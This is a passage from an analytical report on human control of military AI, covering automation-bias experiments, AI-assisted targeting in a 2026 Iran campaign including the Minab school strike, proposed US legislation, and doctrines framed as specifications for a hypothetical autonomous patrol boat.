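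The statement leaves pre-delegation open. A government could program a system in peacetime to retaliate if its capital were destroyed, and argue that a human had made the decision when setting the conditions. The statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so AI may still interpret warnings and propose responses. American and Chinese experts raised a related danger in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders in either country would still decide how to respond, but they might have only minutes to judge whether the other country had attacked.

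By late 2026 the two governments had extended the idea to AI more generally. In its account of Xi's visit to the White House that September, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). In its own account, the United States announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Lonergan considers these confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding, rather than arms control, because they include no enforcement or verification.

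Formal arms control was in poor condition by then. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and that year's Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without consensus. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that there may be more room for agreement on AI's role in nuclear matters than on other nuclear or AI questions. The University of Pennsylvania centre has started a project to find measures that Beijing and Washington might both accept.

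Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the American account of the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

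As Bessent describes it, the understanding covers more than the 2024 statement but requires only human involvement, not human control. The word "major" would also exclude most of what the patrol boat might do by itself, even though a single shot from it could lead to a major operation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

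## Whether human approval amounts to control

Every doctrine compared here relies at some point on a person who approves an attack or can stop one. The lieutenant who approved the strike on the drilling rig spent twenty seconds at the screen, which would satisfy most rules that require only a human in the loop. How much control she had depends partly on how often people in her position notice that the software is wrong.

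Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. It can lead people to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because no alert appeared (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence for it. Armies have to worry about both, since a crew can kill as many people by ignoring a correct warning as by obeying a false one.

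### Experiments on following a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a teammate described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

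Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI switched in an estimated 20% of cases, those with a moderate amount in 25%, and those with the most in 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias among people who know just enough about AI to overrate it. But switching was not always a mistake, since much of the advice was right. Participants had identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly in untimed practice rounds, which is close to guessing, so they had good reason to consider advice.

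Soldiers may be less likely than the public to accept wrong advice from an AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answers an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public.

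Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion much more common than the opposite fault. That figure is probably too high, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice, even those where the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

Another experiment found far more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 participants a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to recall which it was. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and participants then decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58%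 of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.

Holbrook and colleagues did not intend to imitate real targeting procedures. A likely reason for the difference is that the cadets could check the aircraft against the guide, while Holbrook's participants could only remember an image they saw for two-thirds of a second. The lieutenant, who had a coarse picture and an unexplained score, was closer to Holbrook's participants.

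Of the studies, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closest to real targeting. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments on a replica of a military targeting system. It found strong algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, run with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. In this account, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software, but more detailed information removed the difference.

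This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes. Someone can distrust software in general and still miss the one target in fifty that is wrong. Explanations that make people more willing to approve strikes help only if the strikes are justified. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, no participant with a robot adviser described following it blindly, but people don't always know what influenced them.

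### Patriot and Aegis

Two accidents in the Iraq war show how soldiers can defer to automation in combat. In March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and worsened because units defaulted to the automated settings.

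A British inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not answer an electronic identification query, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry criticised the computer's broad criteria for recognising such missiles, the rules of engagement, and training that had not taught the crew to spot false alarms. The crew were in the loop and had three times as long as the lieutenant, but they had little basis for doubting the computer's classification.

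The following year the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 the batteries faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

The US Navy manages automation differently on Aegis, the system that controls air defence on its cruisers and destroyers. The crew can choose among several levels of automation. They also enter rules, called doctrine statements, that specify which objects the system should treat as threats and what it may do without approval. The captain authorises these rules and can change them when the ship moves from open ocean to a busy strait. People therefore exercise much of their judgment before anything appears on the radar, when they have time to think.

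The Navy's record doesn't prove that this works better. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was diving. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived. There are too few such accidents, in circumstances too varied, to compare the two services' error rates. They show, however, that a rule telling crews to trust the computer less would have helped the Tornado but not the airliner.

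### A thousand attacks in a day

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, and AI helped to select targets on a scale that leaves little time to review each one carefully. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. Senior American officials said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). NOTUS reports that Anthropic's Claude also helped with the first day's attacks, one day after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it.

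A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 attacks a day is one every 86 seconds. That is the gap between attacks, not the time anyone spent reviewing them, because several people can review different attacks at once. If R reviewers are on duty around the clock, each attack gets one reviewer, and there are A attacks a day, then:

average review time = 86,400 × R ÷ A seconds

| Reviewers on duty | Average time per attack, at 1,000 a day |
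|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 2,000 | 48 hours |

The rows for 20 and 2,000 reviewers matter most because they match a staff reduction that Kahn and colleagues report. Before the war, 20 people in an American unit used Maven to do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the same reduction applied to reviewers, and 20 of them handled 1,000 attacks a day, the human time available for each attack would fall from two days to half an hour. Nobody has published how many people reviewed targets in the Iran campaign, and the 1,000 attacks included Israeli strikes, which Israel may have reviewed separately.

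An average of 86 seconds per attack proves little by itself. Staff may have studied many of the first day's targets for months before the war, so that the final approval only confirmed earlier work. A single review may also have covered several missiles fired at one base. But if one senior commander must sign off on every attack, that commander still has no more than 86 seconds for each on average, even with a hundred analysts helping.

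Reports from Gaza are a reason to treat such figures with caution. Early accounts described Israeli operators approving targets from an AI system called Lavender within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that those accounts were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. More time would not solve the problem raised in War on the Rocks (2026), that a list made by AI can narrow the choices so much that the reviewer never sees other targets or the option of not striking.

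### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 dead and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so its findings are known only through officials and others who spoke to reporters. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of an adjacent Iranian base, which American forces were attacking. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.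 Two sources confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the initial inquiry pointed to an American strike. Egypt Independent reported that a further investigation reached Central Command in April, and that an official described failures that went back years and through several layers.

Other details come from reporting and may not match the inquiry's conclusions. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the targeting platform displayed the alerts. The military also missed a note identifying the building as a school, according to The Decoder.

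AI's role in the school strike is the least settled question. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, and that officials involved in the unreleased review listed overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes this reporting, but its headline overstates what the officials said. David Petraeus, a retired general, told a conference that he believed a human had made the final decision. Both accounts could be true, because a person can approve a target that software recommends.

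People can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade because officers had the wrong location for their intended target and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Anyone checking the target against those records would have found no error. The same may be true of Minab, where spending half an hour on the file instead of a minute would have helped only if the reviewer looked for newer evidence. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), argued that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law requires however the military compiles its target list.

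If CNN's sources are right, the software also gave a correct warning, and people overrode it because they were in a hurry. That would be a failure of human control, but hardly automation bias.

### Training, design and a slower tempo

The cadets' results are the best evidence that training can help, but they don't show which training helped, or whether training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, against 52% for the comparison group. Their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. The cadets were also students answering a survey for a small amount of course credit, so the results may not apply to officers several days into a war.

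Reviewers may also catch fewer errors as the software becomes more accurate. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation errors when their automated aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An army could counter this by inserting known mistakes into the review queue, as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans. This would keep reviewers alert and let the army measure how many errors they catch.

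Interface design offers more immediate gains. The lieutenant needed to know what a score of 94 meant and which vehicles the software had never seen. For Minab, a platform could have blocked any target whose intelligence had expired until a named officer recorded a new check, instead of showing an alert that a hurried user could ignore. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software can do the tedious work of checking an old record against a new photograph for every target.

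Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how, ideally, AI would take over technical detail and leave people more time for questions such as whether an attack is lawful. But if commanders use the time they save to attack more targets, the time for each one stays the same or shrinks.

Slowing the pace of attacks is the surest way to give reviewers more time. If the coalition had spread its first 1,000 attacks over three days, 20 reviewers would have had 86 minutes for each instead of 29. CSIS argues that human operators cannot handle the amount of data or make decisions at the pace that future wars will demand. A force that pauses may also lose surprise or let a mobile launcher escape. These objections are persuasive for incoming missiles and moving vehicles, but much less so for a building that has been in a database for years,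 since staff can check it before the war starts.

### Which doctrine suffers most if judgment cannot be restored

The doctrine of meaningful human control would be weakened most. It requires a person who knows why the software suggested a target and can judge the attack, so approval without that knowledge does not count and also fails the tracing condition. Its supporters could oppose using AI to produce target lists so quickly, but armies that already depend on these lists are unlikely to agree. Supporters could instead rely on limits on targets, area and time, which don't need an attentive operator. Those limits would not have saved the school, because a rule to strike only military objects fails when the database lists a school as a base.

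If human approval does not amount to control, the United States would still formally meet its own standard, since "appropriate" judgment may take place long before an attack. But the Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop would mean little. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that targeting software has escaped scrutiny because people wrongly presume that it preserves the human role.

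Under China's working paper, someone need only be able to suspend a weapon, so evidence that people approve targets badly does not directly count against its standard. The weak point of that standard is that a supervisor who watches for hours may miss the one attack that needs stopping. None of the experiments above tested that task, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could not measure errors of omission.

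War control depends less on the operator than on leaders who can see where the conflict is going. Even accurate, lawful approvals can work against those leaders. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, and that armies have often held back simply because they could not find or strike everything. Software that produces fifty targets a day removes much of that restraint. After nearly nine months and many thousands of strikes in Iran, the war had not ended and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A reviewer can confirm that a target is genuine and lawful, but someone more senior has to decide whether striking it still serves the purpose of the war.

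## Writing each doctrine as a specification

Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions drive the outcome. The developers of the patrol boat's software would need a doctrine to specify who may authorise force, which acts they may authorise, under what conditions, and what the boat should do by default when it lacks information.

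None of the public texts compared so far supplies all four. Armed forces may have written such specifications for particular weapons and kept them secret. The three specifications below are therefore reconstructions, and officials of the governments concerned might dispute any of them.

The default is easy to overlook because people fill it in without noticing. An officer would read "fire on an attacking craft if it carries no civilians" and "fire on an attacking craft unless it carries civilians" as the same order. But if the sensors can't show who is aboard, and the software treats anything unproven as false, the gun doesn't fire under the first order, because "carries no civilians" counts as false, and does fire under the second, because "carries civilians" counts as false. So every condition needs a third value, "unknown", and the specification needs a rule for what the software does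 in that case.

### Controllability and steerability

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 names two properties an engineer could start from. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system, and steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Jack Shanahan, a former Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum emphasises "the right things" in this respect.

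Both properties are measurable. For controllability, a tester could time how long the boat takes to change course or cease fire after an operator's correction. For steerability, the tester could give the boat new objectives and count how often it follows them. But the memorandum sets no thresholds, and a correction that arrives after the gun has fired can't protect anyone already hit. The memorandum also doesn't specify whose objectives count, beyond requiring respect for the chain of command. Its definition of reliability, performing "as required" under given conditions, depends on somebody having already written down what the boat is required to do.

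A system can have one of these properties without the other. When an enemy jams the boat's link, nobody can monitor or correct the boat, so it is no longer controllable. It may still be steerable, in that it reliably pursues the objectives it had when the link failed. If the government has since changed its mind, a steerable boat will keep pursuing objectives the government no longer wants.

### Six requirements in the Senate's defence bill

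The Senate Armed Services Committee went into more detail in its draft of the annual defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which the website Bill Sponsor reproduces. The main AI section would apply to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI that helps people validate targets or decide to attack them. Such systems would have to meet six design requirements:

- Operators can supervise the weapon during a mission.
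- Commanders or operators can intervene, or end its use of force, at every stage.
- Fail-safes allow manual control when the weapon is degraded, jammed, deceived by false signals or under attack.
- Operators get enough information about the weapon's status and decision logic to understand and control it.
- The system keeps records of target-selection data, decision logic and operators' actions.
- It operates within the law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

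All six apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the first three only "when appropriate given system design". These qualifiers can affect whether the fail-safe requirement applies. If an uncrewed boat's link is jammed, nobody is aboard to take manual control. Its builder could add a second link that is harder to jam, or could argue that manual control is not appropriate given the design.

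The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. The committee tried to supply one by defining two levels, an idea from a bill that Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced (U.S. Senate, 2026). A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. The levels classify weapons by danger and don't specify how much human judgment each requires. An armed patrol boat would presumably be at Level 2 and have to meet every testing requirement in full, but its engineers still wouldn't know when a person has to decide.

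The draft has other gaps that would affect the boat:

1. It exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against "materiel" targets (equipment rather than people). Directive 3000.09 exempts such weapons only from the senior review. The Senate bill exempts them from the six design requirements as well, though its ban on lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment would still apply.
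2. It attaches the directive's stop-or-ask rule to weapons "not designed" to finish an attack within the intended time and area. Read literally, a weapon designed to finish in time needs no fallback for the day it fails to.
3. It covers targeting software in one subsection, but another exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A lawyer could use the exemption to argue that a program ranking targets on a headquarters server is outside the rules after all.
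4. It tells readers not to interpret the section as preventing rapid deployment of AI in a crisis or war, which is when the boat is most likely to fire.

Another section is more helpful on who may give orders. It would require regulations that keep force under "a clear, accountable, and identifiable human chain of command", and operational plans that specify who authorises and supervises each system's use of force. But it also describes Directive 3000.09 as requiring that "all individuals in the human chain of command" be allowed to control the system. An engineer who took this literally would let everyone from the operator to the president command the boat, and would need a rule for conflicting orders.

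### The bill's fate in Congress

The committee approved the bill in June by 18 votes to 9. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona voted against it, although the six requirements come from his own bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, he objected to the defence bill's cost and to President Trump's defiance of Congress in going to war with Iran. They write that Kelly's provision would effectively override Trump's order to rewrite Directive 3000.09. A statute outranks a directive, but the text has so many qualifications that the Pentagon would keep considerable freedom. The same section makes it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable.

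Other Democrats had their own versions. For example, Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* sought to regulate the design and safety of semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones.

On 14 July the Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill because the vote, 50 to 46, fell short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). Democrats blocked the bill because of the Iran war rather than the AI sections, and most House Democrats gave the same reason for opposing the House version, which passed 216 to 212 on 22 July (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

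The House committee text instead directed the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This wording clearly covers targeting software, but it leaves the rules to the Pentagon.

In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published on 22 October, the Center for American Progress still urged Congress to include robust limits in the final bill. The watchdog group POGO describes the bill as "almost done" in an undated update. Until Congress publishes an agreed text, the six requirements are a proposal that engineers can learn from but don't have to follow.

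### A jammed link and a fast craft

A hypothetical case shows what each doctrine would require of the software. Two governments claim the same waters and have exchanged threats for a week, but neither has fired. One of them has sent an uncrewed armed patrol boat. At 14:00 its operator confirms its orders to patrol until 18:00 and fire only in self-defence. At 14:50 somebody jams the boat's communications link.

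At three o'clock the boat is lying still when its radar detects a craft 3,000 metres away, heading straight for it at 20 metres a second. The craft doesn't answer the radio. It might be a drone full of explosives, a coastguard crew coming to board, or smugglers who haven't noticed the boat. The camera can't show whether anybody is on the craft.

Suppose the gun must open fire by the time the craft is 600 metres away if it is to stop it. Then:

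time to decide = (distance − 600) ÷ closing speed

If the boat stays where it is, it has 2,400 ÷ 20 = 120 seconds. If it turns and runs at 15 metres a second, the craft closes at only five metres a second, and the boat has 480 seconds. Running allows six more minutes for the jamming to end and for the camera to identify the craft, but it also means leaving waters the government claims.

The specification must therefore cover more than whether to fire, because the boat can sound a siren, flash lights, turn away, fire a warning shot, or fire to sink.

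### The stage of the conflict and the leaders' aims

Under war control, the permission depends on the kind of conflict and what the leaders want from it. The table is based on the reading of this doctrine that puts restraint before initiative.

| Part | War control, restraint first |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The stage of the conflict and the leaders' aim for these waters, each with the time they last confirmed it; the craft's type and track |
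| Permission rule | In a military crisis, fire only at a weapon about to hit |
| Default | Do not treat an unidentified craft as a weapon; never move to a higher stage without a new order |
| Resulting act | Signal, turn away and hold fire, even if that means losing the boat |

If initiative comes first, the boat's default would instead be to treat a craft that ignores its warnings as an attacker, hold its position and fire at 600 metres.

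The stage is hard to specify because PLA authors leave the boundaries between stages vague. The simplest solution is for headquarters, not the software, to decide the stage and send it to the boat as a signed message with an expiry time. The boat should not infer a higher stage from the jamming, because anyone with a jammer could then make it escalate.

But the boat's copy of the leaders' aim can go out of date. Suppose the leaders revise that aim at random, on average once every six hours. The chance that the copy is out of date after t hours is 1 − e^(−t/6), which is 15% after one hour, at three o'clock, and 49% after four hours, at six o'clock. The real chances would probably be higher, because an opponent is most likely to jam the link when something important is happening. A government can use such an estimate to choose when the message expires, but it must also decide what the boat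 does after that.

Aims are even harder to specify. If the leaders want to keep talks alive, the boat should not sink a coastguard vessel. If they want to hold their claim to the waters, it should not run. They probably want both, so the specification must include how much risk to one aim they will accept for the sake of the other. Leaders often prefer not to say, even to their own staff. They also have reason not to store the answer on a boat, since an opponent who captured it might learn how far they were willing to go. They could send only the resulting permissions, such as "turn away if approached", and keep the reasons at headquarters. The opponent would then learn less, but without the reasons the software couldn't adapt to events the permissions didn't cover.

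China's working paper for the UN gives a simpler answer than war control does. Under the paper, this boat should not fire by itself at all, because nobody can suspend it.

### A value for every context

The American specification depends less on the conflict and more on paperwork from before the patrol.

| Part | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The uses and targets that officials approved; the rules of engagement; the limits on time and area; the craft's behaviour |
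| Permission rule | Fire if the approval covers this use, the craft meets the test for self-defence, and the boat is within its limits |
| Default | If the boat can't finish within its limits, stop or ask an operator; with no link, stop |
| Resulting act | Fire at 600 metres if the approval covers unidentified craft, otherwise hold fire |

Two identical boats could therefore act differently because of documents that no outsider has seen. It is also unclear whether a boat counts as a supervised weapon while nobody can supervise it. The Senate bill would define that category by whether the weapon's *design* lets operators override it, so a jammed boat would apparently remain exempt from the six requirements. If the craft has a crew, the answer may depend on whether "materiel" includes a vessel with people on it.

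American rules of engagement let forces defend themselves against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Intent is the difficult input. The craft is moving fast, hasn't answered the radio call and is heading straight for the boat, and somebody is jamming the link. An officer might reasonably see this as an attack. But the jamming may also have kept the craft's crew from hearing the call, so the software shouldn't count the jamming and the silence as two independent signs of hostility.

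The specification must then define "appropriate" for every context. Suppose the right level of judgment depends on the boat's mode (three options), the kind of target (four), the setting, such as open sea or a fishing ground (five), and whether the link is working, degraded or lost (three). That makes 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 180 combinations for one boat. An engineer can quickly build a table of them, but only officials can decide what level of judgment each one requires. They would have to decide, for instance, whether a boat with no crew may kill people to save itself. A crewed ship's right to defend itself protects its sailors, while this boat would be protecting only a machine and any information the opponent could get from it.

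Officials could group many of the cells together. The Senate committee's two levels are an extreme example, since they put the boat in the same class in an empty ocean as in a crowded fishing ground.

### What the operator understood

Meaningful human control requires facts about a person as well as about the craft.

| Part | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Who set the limits, and what they knew about the boat and the waters; whether anyone can intervene now; whether people may be aboard the craft |
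| Permission rule | Fire only if a person foresaw and judged this kind of attack, within narrow limits, and the target is not a person |
| Default | Hold fire if nobody can intervene or people may be aboard |
| Resulting act | Signal, turn away and hold fire |

The act is the same as under war control with restraint first, but a tester could tell the two specifications apart by changing one fact. If the camera showed an uncrewed craft packed with explosives, war control would let the boat fire on it as a weapon about to hit. The Red Cross's version of meaningful human control would still require a supervisor who could intervene. The Dutch version might allow the shot if the operator had planned for such an attack before the boat sailed.

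In 2022 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, most of them at Delft University of Technology, built on the tracking and tracing conditions to propose four properties that can help engineers test a system against this doctrine. Their examples were self-driving cars and hiring software, so applying the properties to a patrol boat is an extrapolation.

Their first property is an explicit statement of the morally significant situations in which the system may operate. For the boat, this could be a chart that excludes fishing grounds, plus a list of conditions such as "working link" and "no unidentified craft within three kilometres". A tester would break each condition in turn and check that the boat stopped using force. The second property is that people and software interpret the situation compatibly. The operator and the boat's software should apply the label "attacking craft" to the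 same vessels, and a tester can give both the same recordings and count the disagreements.

The third is that people bear responsibility only in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. In the example, nobody could have stopped the gun during those 120 seconds, so whoever set the limits would have to answer for a shot, provided that person had the authority to set tighter ones. The fourth is an explicit link between the machine's actions and the acts of people who are aware of their responsibility. Each shot should be traceable in the boat's records to a named person's decision.

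These tests improve on asking whether control was "meaningful", but the operator's understanding is still hard to measure. The Senate bill would require regular checks on whether operators can identify targets and assess threats manually. That skill is useful when the software fails, though an operator could have it and still be unable to predict what the boat will do.

In a more direct test, the operator would predict what the boat would do in 20 described situations before each patrol, and would need 18 correct answers to pass. If the questions are independent, an operator whose true accuracy is 70% would pass only about 4% of the time. But an operator whose true accuracy is 90% would fail about a third of the time, so a navy with few operators would be tempted to lower the pass mark. More questions would distinguish these two operators better but take more time before each patrol.

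Even a perfect score would cover only half of what the doctrine requires. It would show that the operator understood the boat, but not whether they understood the waters at three o'clock, ten minutes after the link had failed. The software can record the age of the operator's last picture and hold fire once that age exceeds a limit. Someone would have to choose the limit, and a picture that can be safely relied on for an hour on an empty sea may be useless after five minutes near a fishing port.

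## Auditing compliance

Suppose the patrol boat with the jammed link sinks the approaching craft at 15:01, when the craft is still 1,800 metres away. The gun did not have to fire until the craft was within 600 metres. Firing early lost a minute in which the link might have returned or the camera might have shown who was aboard. An auditor could learn this only from the boat's own records, and whether the early shot was a breach depends on the doctrine.

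| Doctrine | Who could check | What they could see | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| War control | The Central Military Commission and its inspectors | The boat's records and the leaders' orders; outsiders see only how the conflict develops | Force beyond what the leaders had permitted |
| China's position at the UN | China's own testers and weapons reviewers | The design and test results | A weapon in service that nobody can suspend |
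| Appropriate human judgment | Pentagon testers and lawyers, congressional auditors and committees | Test results, approvals and waivers, some of them classified | Fielding the boat without a required approval, or using it outside that approval |
| Meaningful human control | The state's own investigators; the Red Cross, UN inquiries and courts, with less access | Wreckage, video and witnesses; internal records only if the state provides them | Nobody understood and judged this kind of attack, or nobody can answer for it |

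An audit before fielding can prevent harm, but testers have to guess what an enemy will do. Monitoring during use catches faults that the tests missed, if the weapon keeps good records. Investigators can examine real events afterwards, but the people with the most to lose from an investigation often hold the evidence.

### The Pentagon's testers

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the main independent check on American weapons before the military fields them. Congress created it in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The director reports to Congress as well as the defense secretary, so lawmakers can learn that a weapon doesn't work even if the service buying it disagrees. For the patrol boat, a realistic test would include jamming, decoys and fishing vessels in the way.

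In May 2025, Hegseth sharply cut the Pentagon's operational testing office, limiting it to 30 civilian posts and ending its contractor support. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 89 authorised civilian posts at the testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. An August letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites the same audit but gives the starting figure as 126. The testing office also shortened its oversight list from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. By GAO's count, there were about three programmes per post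 before the staff cut and nearly six just after it. If the list has stayed at 173, the ratio fell to about four after some posts were restored.

These averages understate the loss, because the contractors also managed the central collection of raw test data. According to the letter, staff could not access it for about two months. They also had less access to secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

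The office may shrink further. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $336.1 million for its account in 2026 and a request for $112.4 million in 2027, a cut of two-thirds. Congress may reject the cut. ArcaMax reported that for 2026 Congress agreed on about $18 million more than the White House had requested, and that negotiators criticised the staff cuts.

At the same time, the Senate's defence bill would give the office the added job of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, according to the Arms Control Association. The bill would also give the new drone command some testing authority of its own, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). A command that runs its own tests may find faults sooner, but it also wants the drones, so its tests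 can't replace an independent office's.

The testing office may not oversee some weapons at all. The Pentagon has a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", for prototypes and other equipment it wants quickly. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such efforts. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office's staff had warned that the services could use this route to avoid legally required tests. If the navy bought the patrol boat this way, the officials conducting the senior review might have to rely on the navy's own tests.

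Hegseth has a point about slow testing. Troops may fight with worse weapons while they wait, and a year-long test is poorly suited to software that changes every month. These are reasons to test earlier and more often, as GAO recommended in December 2025, and it is hard to see how having fewer testers would help. According to the August letter, the department had carried out none of GAO's 13 recommendations, and by May it had offered no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

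The public has also lost access to the testing office's unclassified annual reports. By 31 July 2026 they were no longer on its website, although the law requires an unclassified version for Congress.

### What Congress and the public learn

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that Congress has added a new reporting duty in each of its last three annual defence acts. The 2024 act requires reporting on changes to Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires notice of waivers. The relevant section, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the notice to be unclassified but allows a classified annex, and it adds legal reviews to the annual reports.

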